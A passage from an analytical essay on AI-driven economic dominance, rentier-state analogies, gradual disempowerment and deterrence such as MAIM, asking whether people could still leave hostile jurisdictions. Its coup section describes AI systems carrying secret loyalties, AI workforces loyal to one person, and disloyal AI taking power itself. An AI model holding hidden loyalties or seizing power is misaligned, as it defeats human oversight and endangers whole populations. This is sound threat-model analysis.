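Space also matters to exit because almost no unclaimed land is left on Earth for founders of new jurisdictions. If people could ever settle in space, it would be the closest equivalent to the unknown islands in Scott Alexander's Archipelago, unless one power had already claimed it.

### One company against the world

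Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by being the first to automate its research, then using its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. It would then control almost all of the world's intellectual labour, including the work done by AI, but very few of the world's factories and machines.

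The world's stock of productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. The company would have to build capital that reproduced itself. If it began with $1 trillion and doubled that every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Time to double | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
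|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | just under 9 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

These figures assume that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave competitors plenty of time to catch up. In a later note he found the company's success more plausible, because AI software might improve enormously before the race to build factories began.

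A company would have some advantages over a country. It can coordinate its decisions more easily, and it can refuse sales that would help competitors. But it would need its host government not to intervene while it gained enough industrial power to threaten the state. Davidson thinks the government would have very strong reasons to intervene, and that the company's success is plausible but unlikely.

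### How a lead can feed on itself

Davidson's equation has only one source of accelerating growth. Sytsma (2026) modelled several for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and each can be a country or a bloc. Sytsma used it to study when an early lead fades and when it reinforces itself, becoming what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage.

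The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- *x*, the gap in technology, meaning how good each side's AI is
- *z*, the gap in deployment, meaning how much work each side has AI doing
- *h*, the gap in the hardware available to run it

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to its rival's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about a hundred times as much. The income gap, *y*, combines the gaps in technology and deployment. If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, *y* is *x* + *z*, so a leader with twice its rival's technology and twice its deployment has four times its income.

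The leader begins with a head start lasting between three months and two years. After it fades, the gaps change each year by

change in *x* = *λ*₁*x* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = *λ*₂*z* + *ρx* − *τ* × (the excess of *z* over *h*, if any)

change in *h* = *λ*₃*h* + *μy*

The most important number is *λ*₁, which describes how a technological lead changes if nothing else affects it. If *λ*₁ is negative, the follower gradually catches up by copying. At −0.14, half the gap disappears in about five years. If *λ*₁ is positive, the gap widens because better AI helps the leader build still better AI. Sytsma assumes that *λ*₂ and *λ*₃ are always negative, so leads in deployment and hardware fade unless something renews them.

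The other terms describe how one gap affects another. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (*β*), and better AI gets used more (*ρ*). A shortage of hardware holds back deployment (*τ*), but a richer economy can buy more hardware (*μ*).

Within the ranges Sytsma uses, a positive *λ*₁ always makes the lead grow. With a negative *λ*₁ and plenty of hardware, it still grows if

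*βρ* > *λ*₁*λ*₂

Suppose *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both −0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower is steadily copying the leader's technology. When hardware is scarce, income can create a similar loop. It buys hardware, which allows more use of AI, and that use improves the AI and raises income again. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader, because the leader can afford to relieve its shortage sooner than the follower can.

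### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 20% of the runs, the two sides were converging. In 39% to 62% of them, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. The exact share depended on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded. With a gap that large, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

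Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-accelerating AI progress (a positive *λ*₁). They took about ten years on average. The other 82 usually took longer, and nearly all of them reached the gap by reinvesting income in hardware.

It would be a mistake to read the percentages as probabilities. Sytsma drew *λ*₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws assumed self-accelerating progress from the start. About 2,500 runs should therefore have had a positive *λ*₁, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5% of the others did. The overall share can be recalculated for readers who think self-acceleration more or less likely:

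| Chance of self-accelerating progress | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's draws) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

Even these figures depend on the ranges for the other numbers in the model, and Sytsma acknowledges that some of those ranges have no historical evidence behind them. The contrast between 5% and 78% is more useful than either figure alone. In this model, extreme dominance is rare unless better AI lets the leader improve AI faster than others can copy it.

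The model does not explicitly include trade in goods or services, although trade was the first obstacle Davidson considered. It treats everyone but the leader as a single follower that cannot form or break alliances, and it assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under its owners' control. Sytsma also stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not by itself let the leader coerce anyone and need not be permanent.

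### Acting after the leader is ahead

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do if it waited until the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to chips and other supplies. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

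| Policy | Strength | With self-accelerating AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial didn't prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by about a year with self-accelerating AI and about seven years without it. Strong denial worked better when it started earlier, at a smaller gap, stopping about a quarter of the self-accelerating cases.

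The poor results in those cases partly reflect how Sytsma defined the policies. Even strong denial lowers *λ*₁ by only 0.06, which leaves it far above zero in a run that began at 0.3. A policy that spread the leader's technology much more widely might do better, but Sytsma didn't test one. The figures without self-acceleration come from only about 80 runs.

A follower can also impose these restrictions only if it controls something the leader needs. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, for instance, but most countries have nothing comparable. (A follower might instead threaten to sabotage or attack the leader's AI projects.)

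### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

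The estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's main index of capabilities, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, which is itself a small attempt to slow diffusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

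A rough calculation connects this finding to the RAND model. Sytsma set the upper limit for *λ*₁ by supposing that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lead after others have copied what they can. With ordinary software progress at 1.4 a year in logarithms, this gives

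0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Replacing the 4 with METR's 1.9 gives about 0.16. At that rate, a technological lead would take more than four years to double by itself. This would put *λ*₁ above zero but well below the top of Sytsma's range. However, the formula assumes that only the leader has automated its research, and the quarter is a guess. If competitors are speeding up just as much, their distance from the leader is more informative than the leader's own pace.

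### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a good measure of diffusion because anyone can use them, including a government with no AI industry. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Despite this lag, open-weight models can be formidable. According to an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users.

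The followers may be further behind than the measured lags suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers tuned their models to the public questions. Leading companies may also have better models that they have not yet released.

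It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In the same analysis, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. So far, the leader does not appear to be pulling away from its rivals.

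But the same lag in days leaves followers further behind when progress is faster, so a short lag is reassuring only if copying speeds up along with invention. If the leading models' abilities double every 5.5 months, a model 93 days behind trails by a factor of about 1.5. If they doubled every month, it would trail by a factor of 8, and if they doubled every two weeks, by a factor of 100.

### One AI power or many

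Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, doubts that rivals could keep up by copying the leader. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times as fast, a rival's engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would hold the secrets that thousands of employees hold now. Kokotajlo therefore thinks that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of months or years, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. At a hundred times the usual speed, six months of progress would equal 50 ordinary years. He says a lead of about 20 years in military technology has arguably been decisive over the past century.

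Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that even second-best AI might be good at copying. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind could be far too slow. Davidson agreed this was plausible while software was improving explosively, but thought software might reach a limit while factories still took years to build, giving others time to catch up. The leader would also need companies such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months and deal with the next AI company instead. Much of their disagreement is about how fast factories and robots could multiply.

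The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks many AI powers are more likely to coexist than one is to dominate. For a lead to become decisive, the leader has to improve its AI several times before its rivals catch up. If training a new model takes three to six months and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader hardly has time to improve it once. Millidge also suspects that improvement gets harder as it goes on, because each further step has required multiplying the resources used for training. And a leader that could defeat any one rival might still lose to several, who would have good reason to unite against it, as players in multiplayer strategy games usually do against whoever is winning.

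Millidge's account fits late 2026 better, because the measured lags are about as long as a training run. It would fit less well if AI systems learned to improve themselves without retraining, a possibility Millidge raises. Kokotajlo's scenario is harder to test in advance, because it begins with a burst of progress that current figures cannot rule out.

The argument from alliances is weaker than it looks. In Davidson's example, a coalition of all the rivals cannot win by growth alone if the leader has more than half of world output. The coalition needs to act while the leader's share still looks unremarkable, as in the first ten years of the table. The leader can also offer some rivals access to its AI if they stay out of the coalition, much as France offered land to German princes.

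A world with many AI powers might not give people many places to go either. If ten AI companies operate in one country, their users there still live under one government. Several equally strong powers might also agree to divide people between them, as Cowen feared protection agencies would.

### What residents could lose

If one country outgrew the others but otherwise left them alone, the right to leave would protect its residents as much as it did before. The extraction limit, *b* − *u* + *m*, leaves each resident with at least *u* − *m*, however rich the leader becomes. In this table, the value of the leader's services rises from 30 to 600, while the cost of moving stays at 4.

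| Situation | Rivals' offer *u* | Most the leader can charge | Least it must leave the resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leader pulls ahead | 12 | 22 | 8 |
| Leader pulls ahead, rivals stand still | 12 | 592 | 8 |
| Leader pulls ahead, rivals' offer doubles | 24 | 580 | 20 |
| Leader cuts rivals off, their offer halves | 6 | 598 | 2 |

When the rivals' offer doubles, the leader's residents are better protected than before, even though that offer is a tiny fraction of what the leader could provide. But the right to leave no longer gives them a claim on the leader's new wealth. The leader may share it anyway, because voters insist or because it is generous, and its residents could then be richer than competition between governments has ever made anyone.

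The last row is the dangerous one, and the leader could bring it about at any time. It could stop selling its rivals AI, buy up their land and companies, or tell them to turn emigrants away. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income could do little to resist, and it could not expect to win a war. Its independence might be secure in law but would last only as long as the leader tolerated it.

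The leader's admission policy matters most for people in the other countries. Suppose the leader offers newcomers a life worth 50 after tax, while their own government provides services worth 30. That government's extraction limit is 30 − 50 + 4, or −16, so it would lose people even if it charged them nothing. To keep them, it would have to improve enormously, find someone to subsidise it, or stop them from leaving. If the leader admits nobody, the limit goes back to 22, and these people have the same choices as before but no access to most of the world's wealth.

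Davidson's argument gives some reason to expect the leader to close its borders. To outgrow the world, it has to keep its technology from spreading, and people who move take what they know with them. A leader trying to do this would be wary of foreigners who might take the technology home, and even more wary of letting its own engineers emigrate.

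## Oil states and the prospect of governments that do not need their residents

The leading country in Davidson's analysis would have reason to stop its engineers from emigrating, because it would still need them. If AI could do their work too, the government might lose nothing when people left, and a threat to leave would have no force. No government has ever been completely in that position, but some that live on oil revenue have been partly in it.

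Political scientists call oil states rentier states because they live on rents, such as foreigners' payments for oil, more than on taxes from their own people. Venezuela shows how little such a government may mind losing residents. Nearly eight million people, about a quarter of the population, left in the decade after 2014. Ireland had treated a slower loss in the 1950s as a national emergency, but Venezuela's rulers made no comparable effort to win people back. The departures still hurt the government, because even an oil state needs some of its people. Engineers from the state oil company were among those who left, and oil production collapsed.

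### Oil money and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. After adjusting for income, past government and other differences, Ross estimated that oil lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 if the country was as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria. The predicted drop was larger in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, it was 0.93 points at an income of $800 a head and 0.16 points at $8,000.

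Oil money might hinder democracy because it lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, so that people demand less of it. It can also pay for more police and soldiers, and a country can get rich on it without the social changes that usually help democracy. Taxes seem to explain only a little of the effect of oil, since Ross's estimate of it fell by about a sixth when he accounted for how much each government relied on them.

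Countries differ in ways other than oil, however, and Ross reported in a footnote that the effect disappeared when the analysis compared each country only with its own past. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the same kind of comparison using data back to 1800, and found no sign that oil blocked democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries were uninformative. No country produced even $100 of oil per head before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often, and Andersen and Ross now found that the effect of oil remained when they compared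 each country with its own past.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the negative link between oil and democracy comes almost entirely from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The smallest of these are a misleading sample because oil helped them survive as separate states. Similar sheikhdoms without oil became part of larger countries, so they don't appear in the data. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no evidence of a general effect. In Latin America, oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbours, according to research by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link overall that varied considerably between regions.

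Oil probably does help some dictators stay in power. Brausmann and Grieg, in *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators*, found that a large oil or gas discovery cut an autocrat's risk of overthrow by 30% to 50%. There is much less reason to think oil turns established democracies into dictatorships.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the standard counterexample. Drago and Laine (2025) note in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays comparing AI with oil, that its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a national fund. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. The two governments depend on resources to about the same degree, so something else must explain why their people fare so differently.

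Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy*, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Guyana may be a more recent example. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* reports that the country's oil boom has not fundamentally changed its politics.

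Dictatorships differ widely too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per head between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the 1970s, when he had to fight a rebellion.

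### Workers the Gulf states need

In the richest Gulf states, citizens pay little tax, and many hold government jobs that exist partly to share out the oil money. Foreigners do most of the other work. They make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and these states compete with each other and with other countries to recruit them.

The oil states needed foreign workers more than they needed their own citizens, but treated the foreigners worse. Under a sponsorship system called *kafala*, a migrant's right to stay depended on one employer, who could often forbid a change of job. In Qatar and Saudi Arabia, migrants also needed the employer's permission to leave the country. Qatar abolished this rule for most workers in 2018 and for domestic workers in 2020, after years of foreign criticism ahead of the 2022 World Cup. Saudi Arabia loosened its rules in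 2021 but left out domestic workers.

People kept coming because a Gulf job could pay several times what they earned at home. Competition protected them only until they arrived. After that, employers had good reason to keep them from leaving. In 2011 the Emirates let workers whose contracts had ended change employers without permission. The economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that pay then rose for migrants already in the country and fewer of them went home, but new recruits earned less.

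Gulf states do respond when they stand to lose workers. In 2018 the Philippines stopped sending workers to Kuwait after the murder of a Filipina maid, and it lifted the ban once Kuwait had agreed to let workers keep their passports and phones. The ban worked because Kuwaiti households wanted the maids, and it would have achieved little if those households had owned robots that could do the housework.

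### Governments funded by AI

Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments look after ordinary people because people bring in revenue and can threaten their rulers' power.
2. Once AI can do almost all work more cheaply, people earn little that a government can tax.
3. Governments live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems.
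4. Schools and welfare no longer bring in revenue, so governments cut them. Any government that kept paying would fall behind its rivals.

Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be worse than the curse of oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. AI could replace both. As a warning sign, they suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

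The comparison of Norway with Congo makes that a poor warning sign by itself. The first step is also incomplete. Rich democracies typically spend more on pensions than on schools, although pensioners do little paid work and pay less tax than workers do. They get the money largely because they vote and because other voters expect to grow old. This supports the part of the argument about power and weakens the part about revenue. (Today's pensioners do depend on workers who pay for them, and those workers could refuse.)

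The second step could fail if people still want humans to do certain jobs. Drago and Laine answer that parents may prefer a human teacher, but somebody still has to pay for the school. That seems right for most public services. A few million rich customers could keep some musicians and nurses in work, but hardly a whole population.

### Losing control without a coup

Drago and Laine focus mainly on what powerful people would choose to do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if nobody intended it. They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People control these systems partly through deliberate choices such as voting and shopping, but also because the systems cannot work without human labour. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer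 spending makes up about 70% of output.

Competition then pushes people out of decision-making. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses to one that lets AI decide, and a state whose officials take weeks to act loses to one that acts in minutes. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but together they remove people's influence. Politicians might still hold elections while relying on AI for advice on what the law is, how to change it and what voters will accept.

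Kulveit and colleagues think that using one part of society to counter trouble in another, the usual remedy, could backfire. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. In the milder outcome, people would be rich but have little say in government, while in the worst, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford to live.

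Moving abroad would offer little protection. A country that refused to hand decisions to AI might be the best place to live, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the strongest economies could be those whose people have the least control. That country could then be as defenceless as Hirschman's forest bands. Emigrants would also find much of the new culture there, since the same AI companions and news feeds would probably work in both countries.

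The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress. An interruption is possible, though METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic in late 2026. A more basic difficulty is that people can control things they don't work on. A retired shareholder who has never set foot in a company's factory can still vote to replace its managers and collect a dividend. If AI systems faithfully served their owners, the owners' influence could survive the loss of their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise so much AI work at such speed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI can be trusted to represent people who cannot check what it does.

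A slow loss of control also gives people time to resist, but they would have to notice it while their votes and strikes still mattered. That might be hard, because incomes could be rising at the same time.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Power could also change hands suddenly. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today rely on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. AI better than human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could make those people unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a coup might then happen. The head of a government or an AI company could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to that person. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or civil service later adopts. Or a few officials could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and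 use it to plan and carry out a takeover. Forethought, which published the report, thinks such a coup could happen even in established democracies.

A plot is more likely to be exposed if it needs more helpers. Suppose each helper has an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. If the plot needs ten people, there is a 90% chance that none of them will. If it needs a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. A thousand copies of one AI model count as roughly one helper, because they will probably all make the same choice. Obedient AI soldiers would have no wish to mutiny, while Moldbug's code-locked weapons would only have made mutiny useless.

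The same uniformity could defeat a coup. If developers train a model to refuse illegal orders, and the training works, every copy refuses. Governments could also buy AI from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, so that no single hidden loyalty controls all their systems. A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the website LessWrong argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for disloyal AI systems to take power for themselves. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not protect everyone else if a reckless one went ahead.

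Human soldiers and officials would also have to hand over their jobs first. They might refuse if they saw what was coming, but if an army replaces its drivers, then its guards, then its pilots, there may never be a single moment when refusing seems necessary to them.

### When nobody bids

The effect on the right to leave depends on whether people's own government loses when they leave and whether any other government gains when they arrive.

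| | Other governments want newcomers | Other governments don't want newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| **Own government loses when people leave** | It has a reason to treat them better, or to lock them in | It can take more from them, because they have few places to go |
| **Own government loses nothing** | They can escape, but those who stay are no better off | They may leave, but nobody bids for them |

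If only one government stopped needing people, its residents could move to a country that still needed them. But AI could reduce every government's need for people at about the same time. Drago and Laine expect this to leave fewer chances to immigrate, since governments admit foreigners mainly because their work is valuable.

In the extraction-limit example, services cost 18 a year for each resident, so a government interested only in money will admit anyone who can pay more than that. If competition from AI reduces the most a typical person can pay to 5, each newcomer would cost the government 13 a year, and it would stop admitting them. The outside option then falls to 0, even if no country conquers or absorbs another. With moving costs of 4, people would stay even if their own government charged nothing and provided nothing, because leaving would cost them 4 and gain them nothing.

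Pensioners in divided Germany were already in roughly this position. East Germany lost little when they left, and West Germany had little to gain from them but took them in as fellow citizens. People can therefore find refuge in a place where nobody profits from having them, but it helps if someone there feels loyal to them.

### If people own the AI

People who lose their wages could live on dividends from AI companies instead, as residents do in Tiebout's model. Someone whose $10,000 of shares grew a hundredfold would have a million dollars. Governments would have reason to compete for residents with plenty of money to spend and pay in taxes.

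Someone who owns nothing would still have nothing, however fast the economy grew. Governments can also attract capital without admitting its owners, as tax havens do now. Shareholders depend on courts to protect their wealth, and a government that needs neither their work nor their goodwill has less reason to respect their property.

A national fund like Norway's would include people who own no shares, but how well it protected them would depend on whether they kept their payments after moving abroad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government adds a yearly payment of 50 to services worth 30, and that rivals still offer an outside option of 12. If people lose the payment when they move abroad, the extraction limit is 80 − 12 + 4, or 72, and the government can take back the whole payment or attach conditions to it. If they keep the payment wherever they live, their outside option rises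 to 62 and the limit falls back to 22.

Shared wealth also gives citizens a reason to turn foreigners away. Norway's fund was worth about $1.7 trillion in early 2025, for roughly 5.6 million people. If another 100,000 people joined with equal claims on it, each existing citizen's share would fall by about $5,300. Newcomers can now make up for this by working and paying tax. The Gulf monarchies have admitted millions of foreign workers but granted citizenship to very few of them.

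### If democracy survives

Norway is good evidence that voters can keep control of a government that has sources of money besides their taxes. Most of the harm in the oil studies comes from dictatorships that failed to become democracies, so the people with the most to fear may be those who have no vote now. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows oil states after their output peaks and finds that losing oil money helps democracy. An autocrat with growing income from AI might never face that pressure.

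But Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and power stations. Its experience cannot show whether elections would still matter much if AI did that work. Drago and Laine want stronger democratic institutions, but write in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable". They may be too pessimistic, since rulers often accept election results out of habit and belief. Still, a defeated president who could govern without soldiers, officials or taxpayers would find it much easier to stay in office.

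Democracy in one country also does little for the people of another, who cannot vote there. Citizens who no longer need foreign workers may choose to keep them out.

### Cheap generosity

The most hopeful reply is that powerful people could look after everyone while giving up very little. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could create enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, a ruler could keep 99% of output, and the remaining 1% would still equal everything the world produces today. Divided equally among today's population, that would be about $14,000 per person each year, enough to end most poverty.

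Even governments as modestly generous as today's would give a lot if their economies grew enough. Rich countries have a target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and on average they give less than half of that. If their economies grew a hundredfold and they gave 0.3%, their aid would equal 30% of what they produce now.

Competition between powers would increase the disadvantage of being generous, as Drago and Laine argue, but perhaps not by much. Suppose two powers double their output every year, and one grows 1% more slowly because it gives away 1% of its output. After ten years it is about 7% smaller than the other. That might matter in a very close arms race, but in most circumstances a power could accept a gap of that size.

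Scarce goods are a bigger problem, because hundredfold growth would not create a hundred times as much land. If rents and energy prices rose tenfold, someone who now spends 40% of their income on housing and energy would need four times their present income to pay for those alone. A gift of land or a guaranteed supply of energy might then be worth more than money, but it would also cost the giver more.

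Equatorial Guinea shows that low cost alone is not enough to make rulers provide for their residents. Basic health care for children would have taken a small part of the country's $8,000 a head in oil and gas income, but its rulers did not provide it. Oman's ruler did provide it, but rebels in the hills had given him a reason to, and a ruler with an AI-equipped army might no longer have that reason.

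People who live on a government's generosity depend on its goodwill for protection, and threatening to leave won't restore support it has withdrawn. Leaving could still help them find a kinder ruler. Suppose each power has a 20% chance of being willing to support anyone who comes. If there are ten independent powers instead of one, the chance that at least one will take them rises from 20% to 89%. However, a generous power would have to spend a larger share of its output if it were one of ten. If world output grew a hundredfold and that power had a tenth of it, supporting everyone at today's average income would take 10% of its output, compared with 1% if it had all of the world's output.

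## Proposals for keeping exit alive under unequal power

People are more likely to find a government that will take them in when there are several independent powers, so most proposals for protecting exit aim to prevent one power from becoming much stronger than the rest. Others would help people take an income with them when they leave, or would restrain a power that already dominates the others.

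### Threatening to stop a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, other great powers would threaten to disable the project. They would threaten covert sabotage at first and open attack if necessary, because none of them would accept being at the winner's mercy. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that has helped prevent nuclear war. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states could make the standoff more stable by agreeing on how they would escalate and by inspecting each other's data centres.

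If the threat worked, no jurisdiction could take over the others. Few countries besides the United States, China and perhaps Russia could carry it out, but everyone else would benefit from having more than one great power. The Network School example suggested that a second serious bidder provides most of the protection competition can give.

How good at sabotage do the rivals have to be? Let *V* be the value of dominance to the state bidding for it, *C* what a failed bid would cost that state, and *d* the chance that its rivals stop it. The bid is worthwhile if

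(1 − *d*)*V* > *dC*

so the rivals can deter it only if *d* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *C*). With *V* at 100, the chance they need is:

| Cost of a failed bid *C* | Chance of stopping it that rivals need |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 20% |

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have in effect argued that states would be near the top of this table. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

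The rivals also need to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold at AI that designs its own successors without human help. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM*, thinks this stage could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months or years. Rivals would still have to notice that the threshold had been crossed, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the plan assumes. Even with 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much progress had sped up there. A foreign intelligence service might have to risk a war on much less information.

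In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND critique, doubts that the threat is credible at all, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

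Whatever the threat is worth, it expires once the leader succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attempt. With *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, the prize has to exceed 9,100 if *π* is 10%, but only about 122 if *π* is 90%. Nuclear peace depends on keeping *π* low. A state that has lost the race to superintelligence has no way to retaliate, so it has to act beforehand or not at all.

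Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep up technologically, and protect and disperse their own systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend making the United States harder to hurt instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Such protection conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side could seize control. If that is right, protecting data centres is safer than threatening them, but if progress is sudden, the same protection would help a state finish its bid for dominance.

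### Why racing may defeat itself

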